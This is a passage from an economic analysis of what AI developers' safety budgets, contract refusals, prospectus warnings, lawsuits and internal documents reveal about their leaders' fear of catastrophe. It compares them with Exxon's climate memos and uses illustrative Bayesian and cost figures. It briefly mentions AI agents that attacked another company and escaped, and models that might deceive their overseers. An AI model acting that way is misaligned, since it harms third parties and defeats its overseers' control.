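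Billions of dollars would be a large loss, but a company that is suing has reason to give a high estimate. Whether the refusal was a credible signal depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it refused. The Pentagon had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, a figure that Patell and Guest cite. That was a small sum for Anthropic, and any larger loss depended on how harshly the government would respond.

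The company's conduct after March is more informative, because by then it knew much more about the consequences of refusing. It kept its restrictions while it prepared to sell shares, and warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Keeping the restrictions was an installment cost. The company may have held out partly because giving in after such a public refusal would have been embarrassing, and some customers and recruits presumably admired it for holding out. Even so, a developer that didn't care about surveillance or autonomous weapons would have found it much easier to settle.

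The refusal therefore meets Spence's condition well, but as a signal of a belief about what governments should do with AI. Someone certain that AI would always obey its owners could still have refused to help with mass surveillance, and might have been even more determined to, since an obedient system would do the job so well. The Pentagon's terms had little to do with the danger of an AI takeover, so someone who put the chance of one at 25 percent could have accepted them.

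Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of developers whose leaders object to such uses would have refused, compared with 5 percent of other developers, and that fear of misaligned AI made no difference within either group. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 14 as evidence of the objection. If the fear and the objection are unrelated, the refusal has a ratio of 1 for fear, which makes it no evidence of fear at all. But the two may well be correlated. If 60 percent of fearful developers have leaders who object, compared with 40 percent of unafraid ones, the ratio for fear rises to about 1.4, which is still weak evidence.

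Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. A developer might refuse to let its model choose targets because it doubts the model is reliable enough. That doubt is closer to a fear of misalignment than an objection to surveillance is, but a model can be too error-prone for a battlefield without having dangerous aims of its own.

The courts' disagreement also affects what the cost could show about Anthropic's beliefs. If Lin is right that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, then the designation was a penalty for the company's public warnings as well as for its contract terms. Amodei's calls for a slowdown in September and November would then be costly signals about risk, because he made them after learning that such views could bring punishment. The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting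 regulation. On that reading, the designation did not make his warnings costlier signals.

The Pentagon inferred Anthropic's intentions from the company's behavior. Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. If so, the executive sent a signal unintentionally, and it contributed to the company losing a customer.

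The judges who ruled against Anthropic did not have to decide what its leaders believed. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, another developer's refusal would be an even stronger signal of its values, because it would know in advance that it risked the designation. But most developers would probably accept the terms whatever they thought of them, so observers could learn very little about a developer's values from its acceptance.

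## Regulation, recruitment and marketing as other explanations

Safety work helps a developer win customers more often than it drives them away, although Anthropic lost one by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Safety work can also satisfy lawmakers and keep researchers from leaving. Leaders who thought an AI catastrophe impossible would still have these reasons to fund safety, so inferring fear from a safety budget requires estimating how much of the spending these reasons explain.

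### Customers, lawsuits and insurance

A bank that lets an AI agent move money needs to be confident that the agent will follow its instructions. If enough customers will pay extra for that confidence, a developer can profit from safety work even if it considers only next year's sales.

In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its focus on safety may attract business customers and that lapses could cost it revenue. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company's warning that any safety controversy could do significant damage, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency". If a perceived problem can do as much damage as a real one, the company has reason to fund safety work that customers can see, which may not be the work that reduces risk most.

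In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the financial analyst Rolfes calls misbehaving AI a real investment risk, but sees it mainly as an operational problem that grows as agents get more freedom and more access to real systems. Rolfes expects it to lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. A company could worry about all of these even if it put the chance of extinction at zero.

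If an insurer will pay for an accident, a company has less reason to fear lawsuits over it, and so less reason to prevent it. But Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company would then have to bear as much of the loss as it could.

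Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a safety program would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. Without insurance, the program is worth up to $500 million to the developer. If an insurer covered 90% of the loss for a fixed premium, the program would be worth only $50 million. Now suppose the program would instead cut the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The harm is 1,000 times as large, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so the program is worth $10 billion to it, only 20 times as much as preventing the smaller accident was without insurance.

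Liability is therefore a good explanation for spending on accidents that a company could survive, but a poor one for spending on anything much worse. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Liability should also matter more to Google and Meta, which have large businesses outside AI that could pay damages, than to a start-up with few assets. If Google turned out to be more careful than a small rival, liability could explain the difference even if Google's leaders were no more afraid.

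A working insurance market would have given outsiders another estimate of the risk. An insurer that charges 10 million dollars a year to cover a billion-dollar loss presumably puts the yearly chance of that loss at 1 percent or less, since the premium also has to cover staff and profit. The contract states the payout, so observers wouldn't have to guess the size of the loss, as they do when they infer a developer's beliefs from its budget. If insurers can't cover a catastrophe, there will be no such premium for the risk that matters most here.

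The law can also require a company to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could cite that duty to defend safety work that loses money. But the founders chose this legal form, so the duty partly reflects what they already wanted.

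The desire to attract customers doesn't explain all safety spending. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or never release a model if its evaluations showed a need for more testing, and that this could harm its customer relationships. A company that cared only about sales would stop adding precautions once they drove away more business than they attracted. That point may be hard to find, though, because a delay that annoys customers could prevent an accident that would later drive them away.

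If a developer spends on safety only to increase sales, that spending should be visible to customers and follow their concerns. For example, if its largest customers stopped worrying about agents that delete files and started worrying about leaks of confidential data, the developer would move its safety researchers to preventing leaks. A developer that feared catastrophe would keep some of them on problems no customer had mentioned, such as whether a future model could deceive its overseers.

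Commercial incentives may also set a level of safety that outside effort hardly changes. In the model from the earlier calculations, a developer keeps spending until the remaining risk falls to *k*/*L*, whatever the initial risk. Suppose *k* is 1 billion dollars and researchers at a charity publish a method that halves the initial risk. The developer can reach the same remaining risk for about 690 million dollars less (*k* times the natural logarithm of 2). If it was already spending at least that much, it cuts its safety budget by that amount and the remaining risk stays the same.

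Outside work helps if it makes further safety work cheaper, which lowers *k*, or if it addresses a danger that the developer would not have paid to reduce. Incidents can also change how much protection a developer buys. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, customers who had never thought about escaping agents had a reason to. That raised the commercial loss from another escape, so even an unworried developer would buy more protection.

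A developer that feared catastrophe would also cut its budget after the charity's breakthrough, because *L* can stand for any kind of loss. The cut would therefore not reveal the developer's motive or show that it had become less concerned.

### Warnings as advertisements

Some critics think developers talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that existential risk was an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic for five years, because discussing it set the company apart from its competitors and became part of its brand.

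Selling shares gave Anthropic a good opportunity to advertise in this way, since investors pay for power. Readers of the S-1 disagree about how much Anthropic used that opportunity. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public, and counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

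Mowshowitz's comparison is a more direct test of the advertising theory. If talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic should have warned investors at least as strongly as it warned everyone else. But lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, so the prospectus's restraint is only moderate evidence against the theory.

The marketing theory explains developers' public warnings better than their safety spending. A company that wants to look dangerously powerful can give interviews and publish frightening test results, but it gains nothing from a safeguard that nobody hears about. We would therefore expect it to spend more on demonstrating dangers than on removing them. A developer that believed its own warnings would pay for both, and would need the safeguards more than the demonstrations.

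A reputation for safety also attracts critics. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined a coalition in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety "branding" with what the center calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. People hold Anthropic to a standard they may not apply to a company like Meta, which has never made safety its main selling point. Anthropic would probably lose more trust than Meta after the same accident, so it has a commercial reason to keep spending on safety even if its founders stopped being afraid.

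### Rules that a developer might want

Developers may also spend on safety to influence regulation, for example by persuading lawmakers that no new law is needed. Suppose a proposed law would cost a developer 3 billion dollars, and a voluntary safety program would lower the law's chance of passing from 40 to 20 percent. The program would save the developer 600 million dollars on average, so spending 500 million dollars on it would be worthwhile even if there were no danger.

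A developer may have the opposite aim of getting a law passed that hurts its competitors more than itself. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay 100 million dollars a year for audits. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of 50 billion dollars, and 20 percent for one with sales of 500 million. If the small company gives up, the large one may take its customers. A developer that already pays for such audits would have no new costs, so its early safety spending would have given it an advantage under the law. Economists call this strategy *raising rivals' costs*. The broader term *regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to restrain.

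Amodei's second essay on pacing, published in November 2026, outlined legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Lansing doesn't use that term, but thinks Anthropic doesn't want AI regulation "taken out of its own hands". Lansing's main evidence is that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed a far weaker bill, SB 53, which took effect in 2026. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was also quietly pitching its own bill to Congress.

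This record suggests that Anthropic wants to choose its own rules, but it does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs very well. A company that wanted to burden its competitors should have preferred the stronger California bill. Anthropic's opposition also softened. In August 2024, after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

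Lansing is especially critical of Anthropic's own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Fifty deaths is far below what most people mean by a catastrophe, and a lower threshold gives the government more power, so the number is less callous than it sounds. The word "imminent" may matter more, since officials could struggle to show that a model was about to kill anyone. A company might choose such wording because it wanted a law it would never have to obey, or because it was trying to get any law through a reluctant Congress.

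The political risks Anthropic describes also count against regulatory capture as a simple explanation. Anthropic told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might continue to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company thinks this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic still expects to continue its political advocacy. It also says that the rules it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors", whereas regulatory capture would give it an advantage over them.

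Companies list risk factors for whatever might go wrong, so none of this shows that Anthropic expects its advocacy to lose it money. Lansing believes the company weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking. Its relations with the president have also been less hostile than the warning suggests. He once called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but he and Amodei had a private dinner before the White House meeting of AI executives in September. Still, Anthropic could win favors from the administration more easily than by campaigning for rules the president has rejected.

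The threat of retaliation can also lead developers to disclose less. Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for heightened scrutiny, and that this could put it at a disadvantage to "less transparent competitors". A developer worried about AI risk might respond by keeping its concerns and safety work private, and observers would then mistake its silence for confidence.

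A developer that spends on safety to influence regulation would do the safety work that officials check, support rules it already meets, and cut its spending once the threat of a law has passed. A developer motivated by fear of catastrophe would not have that reason to cut. While lawmakers are still deciding, the two motives are harder to tell apart because both can lead to the same spending.

### Agreeing to slow down

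On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. On 12 September, Amodei had published his first essay on pacing AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that this amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

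Companies could profit from an agreement to slow down together even if they didn't fear AI. Suppose two companies split a market of 100 billion dollars equally, and each spends 20 billion a year competing with the other without changing their shares. If both agree to spend only 10 billion, each keeps another 10 billion a year, while customers pay the same price for weaker models. Support for a joint slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of fear than it first appears.

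The four companies didn't act much like an ordinary cartel, which would hide its agreement from the government. Amodei published his proposal and asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. A waiver could protect a cartel too, so a better test is what the companies do with the money they save. Companies that only wanted higher profits would keep it and resist inspection, while companies that feared catastrophe would spend much of it on safety work and let outsiders inspect them.

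The suit's claims are so far unproven, and the plaintiffs also worry about the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to stop the companies from agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

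A developer that takes this risk seriously has a legal reason to prefer safety work it can do alone. It could hire more researchers or test its models for longer, but might avoid promising competitors that it will train more slowly. There is therefore likely to be less coordination than the developers' leaders would like, and its absence doesn't prove that nobody is worried.

### When every company hires an auditor

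The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 made only voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

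These deadlines may make the companies safer, but they also make it harder to tell which ones are worried. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the Accord 90 percent of fearful developers would have hired an outside auditor, compared with 45 percent of unafraid ones. Hiring an auditor would then have been evidence of fear with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the Accord raises those shares to 99 and 90 percent, the ratio falls to 1.1. The outcome is close to pooling, because nearly all developers hire an auditor whether or not they are afraid.

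After the Accord, missing the deadline becomes stronger evidence that a company is unafraid. Under the same figures, 1 percent of fearful developers and 10 percent of unafraid ones would fail to hire an auditor. An observer who initially put the chance that a company was afraid at 50 percent would lower it to 9 percent after seeing the company miss the deadline. Before the Accord, she would have lowered it to about 15 percent.

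Signatories can still differ in how they comply. Stan points out that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. One company could hire a firm in December, give it little access and wait years for a report. Another could let the auditor read its internal safety evaluations and publish the findings by spring. The second company would be doing more than it had promised, and the extra effort would be harder to explain as a favor to the White House.

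A company might still be trying to avoid stricter rules. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force. A company that expects a law might prepare early, or might comply generously in the hope that officials will decide a law is unnecessary. At the White House meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, which is another ordinary reason for the audits.

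Safety teams and auditors from before September 2026 are better evidence of what companies believe about risk, because the companies hadn't yet promised them to the government. Anyone who counts safety staff in 2027 should therefore compare the number with the pre-Accord figure and not attribute the whole increase to growing fear.

### Paying researchers with safety

Developers also need researchers, many of whom care about safety. People usually accept lower pay for a job they like better, and demand more for one that is dangerous or that they disapprove of. Economists call these differences in pay *compensating differentials*. Adam Smith described them in 1776, and in 2004 the economist Scott Stern found them among young biologists with several job offers. Employers who let the biologists publish their research tended to offer them less money.

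Suppose a developer employs 2,000 researchers at a million dollars a year each, and they would accept 10 percent less to work at a company with a serious safety program. The program would then save 200 million dollars a year in pay. If it costs 150 million a year, even a developer with no interest in safety has a financial reason to fund it.

Some of the evidence fits the recruitment explanation. A developer that neglects safety can lose valuable people to a competitor. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of its responsible practices. Coxon had joined the company earlier in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

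Nobody appears to have measured how much pay researchers would give up to work at a company with a better safety program. A fair test would need to compare offers made to the same person, as Stern did, because the company with the better safety program might also have better computers or more valuable shares. High pay at Anthropic would not refute the theory, since its researchers might have demanded more from a company they trusted less.

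The July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 employees shows that concern among staff is common enough for managers to take seriously. Huamani quotes its reference to the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the signatories came from several companies, and we can't call theirs a majority view without knowing how many researchers had the chance to sign. Signing also carried little risk for employees at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. The signatures are stronger evidence of belief at any company whose leaders did not sign.

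Safety programs have not kept all of the most committed people at Anthropic, since Coxon and Benton both left. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company with true believers, people hoping to profit from selling shares, and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anthropic has also split bitterly with the safety movement that helped create it. If recruitment were the main purpose of its safety spending, the company should have tried harder to stay on good terms with that movement. However, it may need the movement less now that its shares attract recruits on their own.

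Besides accepting lower pay, staff can press their employer for safety measures. Redwood Research describes a company whose leaders give the risks much less priority than some of their employees do. Those employees can threaten to quit, perhaps only implicitly, and the leaders concede safety measures up to some fixed total cost. Ideally, the employees choose the measures, since they will ask for whatever they think removes the most risk within that limit. Because they work there, they can also see whether the leaders do what they agreed to.

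Suppose a company has 200 researchers who would each cost $5 million to replace, and its leaders expect 60 of them to quit if it has no safety program. The leaders should be willing to spend up to $300 million on safety measures to keep them. If bidding by competitors doubles the cost of replacing each researcher, that limit rises to $600 million. The leaders could see no chance of catastrophe in either case, and the researchers' own estimate of the risk might not have changed.

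If a company's leaders fund safety work to satisfy their employees, the size of the safety budget reflects the employees' bargaining power, and the choice of projects reflects what the employees believe. But the choice of projects is weak evidence of those beliefs if the employees who complain haven't thought much about the problem, because the leaders can then appease them with whatever is cheapest.

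OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this account fairly well, since it reportedly had more trouble getting chips after Sutskever lost his influence. The account fits Anthropic less well, because its leaders seem to agree with their staff about the risk and so don't need to fund safety work as a concession to them. The founders started the company out of concern about AI, and Amodei's public estimate of the risk is among the highest of any chief executive's.

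Anthropic's employees will nevertheless have some formal power after the sale of shares. They will receive a special class of stock that can vote on limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that appoints most of the directors. If so, employees would not have to rely only on the threat to resign.

If bargaining explains a developer's safety budget, the budget should shrink when committed researchers leave or become easier to replace, even if the leaders' stated views stay the same. This may soon be testable as AI does more of the research. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". AI systems won't resign in protest, so a developer that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to please them. Leaders who feared catastrophe themselves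 would have no such reason to spend less, and might put more computing power into safety research because each dollar spent on it would achieve more.

### What would remain

Developers can spend on safety for regulatory, recruitment or marketing reasons and still sincerely believe that AI is risky. Coxon reportedly thinks that the safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. The same project can please a customer, satisfy an auditor and reassure a chief executive who is afraid of the technology. Estimating how much that fear contributes requires estimating how much the developer would still spend without the other motives.

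It isn't enough to remove them one at a time. Here is an invented budget of 850 million dollars:

| Project | Cost | Who would get the company to fund it even if its leaders had no fear |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring customers' AI agents | $500 million | Customers or regulators |
| Safety team and outside audit | $50 million | Regulators |
| Published interpretability research | $200 million | Staff |
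| Unpublished research on deception by future models | $100 million | Nobody |

If only the customers stopped caring about safety, the company would keep its safety budget the same, because regulators would still want the monitoring. If only the regulators stopped caring, it would cut 50 million dollars, and if only the staff did, 200 million. If all three stopped caring at once, and the leaders had no fear of catastrophe, it would cut 750 million, compared with the 250 million suggested by adding up the separate cuts.

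Only the last 100 million dollars requires another explanation, and fear is an obvious candidate. Fear alone might also have been enough to make the leaders pay for everything else, so it could be a sufficient reason for anywhere from 100 to 850 million dollars of the budget. The lower figure is safer to use in the formula for implied credence. If the private loss is 1,000 billion dollars and the other projects do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the minimum credence is about 0.03 percent. Counting the whole budget would raise it to 0.23 percent.

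The motives rarely disappear together, but sometimes one weakens enough that it is worth watching how companies respond. If the White House lost interest in the Accord in 2027, some companies might dismiss their auditors. A company that kept its auditor would have some other reason, though that reason could be a clause in a contract with a bank rather than a belief about risk.

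## Comparing spending with internal documents and legal disclosures

Outsiders sometimes learn what people inside a company believed, through leaked memos, lawsuits or legally required filings. They can then check whether the company's spending would have led them to the same conclusion. Leading AI developers are too young to provide a good test, but the oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, has a much longer record.

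### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 2015 journalists found internal memos indicating that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet dangerously. To measure what the company knew, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. They found 16 projections of future temperature in seven of the documents and five of the papers. Twelve of the projections came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

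Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, both as warming over time and as warming relative to the change in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. They included the second comparison because a scientist can understand the climate well and still misjudge how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with what happened, depending on the comparison and on whether several scenarios in one graph counted separately. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

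The study also gave each projection a "skill score", where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. Exxon's projections of warming over time averaged 67 percent. The predictions that climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

The forecasts were impressively accurate, but what the scientists told their managers matters more here, since people can sincerely believe a bad forecast. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. A 1982 briefing, marked proprietary, circulated widely among managers and included a graph of the expected warming. Company scientists expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000, and they never suggested that it wouldn't happen.

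Exxon's public statements differed from its internal projections. An internal memo from 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". The company has rejected accusations that it misled people. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against Exxon, so their account of its motives calls for caution, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

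The documents are much better evidence of what the scientists believed than of what Raymond believed. Managers received the forecasts, but some may have distrusted their own scientists.

### What Exxon's budget would have shown

An observer who saw only Exxon's budget would probably have concluded, wrongly, that nobody at the company believed in dangerous warming. At least its scientists did. Exxon kept investing in oil, and by the sceptic's argument about AI developers, people who believed in the danger would have stopped. Supran and colleagues compared the company's statements with its science and did not study its spending, but its continued investment in oil was public knowledge.

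A company's investments may not reveal how likely it thinks a harm is, because the company may bear only a small share of that harm. Suppose an oil field would earn a company $1 billion and cause $5 billion of climate damage, of which the company would bear $10 million. The company would expect to profit even if it were certain of the damage, so it would make the same investment whether it thought the chance of damage was zero or 100 percent.

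Exxon's spending on climate research was a better clue, because a company that thought warming impossible probably wouldn't have built its own climate models. But research is worth most to a company that is unsure. Suppose a company can protect its coastal terminals for 100 million dollars, which would save it 400 million if the sea rises. It should build the defenses if it puts the chance of that above 25 percent. At 25 percent, a study that settled the question beforehand would be worth 75 million dollars. At 1 percent or 97 percent, the study would be worth only 3 million, because the company would probably make the right choice without it. A small research budget could therefore mean that the company is almost sure the sea will rise or almost sure it won't.

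An AI developer might cut its budget for testing dangerous capabilities because it had become convinced that its models were harmless, or because it had become convinced that they were dangerous and wanted to spend the money on safeguards.

Five of the twelve Exxon documents with projections were published papers, so an observer could have learned more by reading them than by studying the company's spending. AI developers' safety researchers also publish a great deal, but their papers, like Exxon's, are better evidence of what the researchers believe than of what the chief executive believes.

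Exxon is also an imperfect guide to AI developers because its leaders expressed less concern in public than its scientists did in private, whereas several AI leaders publicly warn of catastrophe. Some critics suspect them of exaggerating, but Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, says many executives tone down their fears for the press. Settling this would require something like Exxon's 1982 briefing, with a developer's staff estimating the risk for managers who had decisions to make. Fortune (2026) made a related complaint that Coxon's warning needed more information and "receipts".

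### OpenAI's founders in court

The closest thing to such a record for AI comes from a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. It produced evidence of what the founders wrote when OpenAI was new and what they said in court about ten years later.

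Emails made public through the litigation show that risk was part of the founders' reasoning from the start. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email was private, but Altman had reason to persuade Musk, who was rich and already known to fear AI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he wanted could let him become the dictator.

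These emails are good evidence that the founders discussed the dangers of AI long before they had a product to advertise, but poor evidence of how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was. Sutskever and Brockman were worried about who would control AI, and a person can fear that a dictator will use an obedient AI while thinking it very unlikely that an AI will rebel.

Brockman didn't write his journal for anyone to read, which makes it the most revealing of the documents, though mainly about money. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the economics, according to Fortune's trial coverage (2026). Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman asked this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

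Brockman wrote another entry after a meeting in November 2017, at which he and Altman had again assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says that Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie". Fortune quotes more conditional wording, that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit "if three months later" they were doing something else. Brockman may have been planning to deceive Musk or warning himself against it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in her order sending the case to trial.

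Inferring beliefs from OpenAI's spending requires some knowledge of its leaders' aims, and the journal provides evidence about those aims. It shows that one founder wanted to be very rich, so a commercial decision by OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that its leaders thought AI was safe. He could have wanted a billion dollars and also feared that AI would cause extinction, but the entries don't give his estimate of that risk.

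Lawyers also chose the entries, looking for embarrassing ones. Suppose a sincere founder writes something that sounds greedy in 1 percent of his journal entries, and an insincere one does so in 5 percent. If each writes 500 entries, there is a 99 percent chance that the sincere founder's journal contains at least one damaging line, and the insincere founder's almost certainly does too. Finding such a line therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely helps distinguish the two. Reading the whole journal would help much more, because the sincere founder's would contain about 5 greedy-sounding entries and the other's about 25. Supran and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing every temperature projection in the Exxon documents they had, although archives may be incomplete.

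The testimony was less informative than the writing. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman testified that OpenAI could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI only by becoming a for-profit company. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, while Altman said Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side's story was reassuring.

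All three men had a great deal to gain from being believed. Altman and Brockman were defending themselves and their company, and Musk runs a competitor. Witnesses can go to prison for lying under oath, but it is very hard to prove that someone lied about what his motives were in 2017. Where Brockman's testimony and his journal conflict, the journal is the better guide to what he was thinking then. It is weak evidence of what he believes now, since he has had nine years to change his mind.

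### Altman's view of safety work

The New Yorker's April 2026 reporting bears more directly on why OpenAI spends what it does. Altman told reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that OpenAI would still run safety projects, but that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety.

Altman's remark is an awkward admission for the head of an AI company because it could put off recruits who care about safety. That makes it more believable than a boast. But the remark is about a tradition of research, and doesn't give his estimate of the danger. It is consistent with him thinking that catastrophe is unlikely, or that this kind of research achieves little, and either belief would lead him to spend little on it.

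### Why companies list so many risks

Anthropic's S-1 is a different kind of evidence, because lawyers wrote it knowing that investors might sue over it. The Securities Act of 1933 allows investors to sue if a company's registration statement contains an important false statement, or omits a fact that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, signing officers and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they took reasonable care. The State of AI noted the change this made for Anthropic, which for years had been able to talk about existential risk with few consequences.

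These penalties don't make a warning in a prospectus very credible, because companies mainly face them for warning too little. The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require companies to describe the important factors that make their shares risky. The rules discourage generic warnings, but an unnecessary warning is far less dangerous to a company than a missing one. Specific warnings can also help a company defend itself in court if its shares later fall.

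Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026 for $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Suppose that including a sentence about catastrophe would lower those proceeds by 0.01 percent, or about $8 million, and that omitting it would lead to $8 billion in damages if AI caused a catastrophe and investors survived to sue. The company should then include the sentence if it puts the chance of such a catastrophe above 0.1 percent. Leaders who put the risk at 25 percent and leaders who put it at 0.2 percent would both include it.

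The sentence may have cost even less than that. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that some investors welcomed the attention the warnings attracted before the sale. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about security or operational failures that would cost money. But another investor, Paul Kedrosky, said that opinions varied widely, and that some investors thought talk of doom could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading. The warning evidently didn't frighten many buyers away, but nobody knows whether the price would have been higher without it.

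### How Anthropic worded its warning

In the filing's best-known sentence, Anthropic says that people "both within our organization" and among researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Its conditions matter, and DMNews points out that people who treat the sentence as a confession skip them.

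The sentence also doesn't say that Anthropic's leaders share the concern. It would be true even if only one researcher had raised it and every director disagreed. By October at least one researcher, Hubinger, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, so leaving the subject out would have looked very strange. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would turn such odds into a risk factor.

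Investors would have learned more from a sentence beginning "we believe". The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't sincerely hold, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had to confirm that the company held the belief. They avoided this by reporting what others had said.

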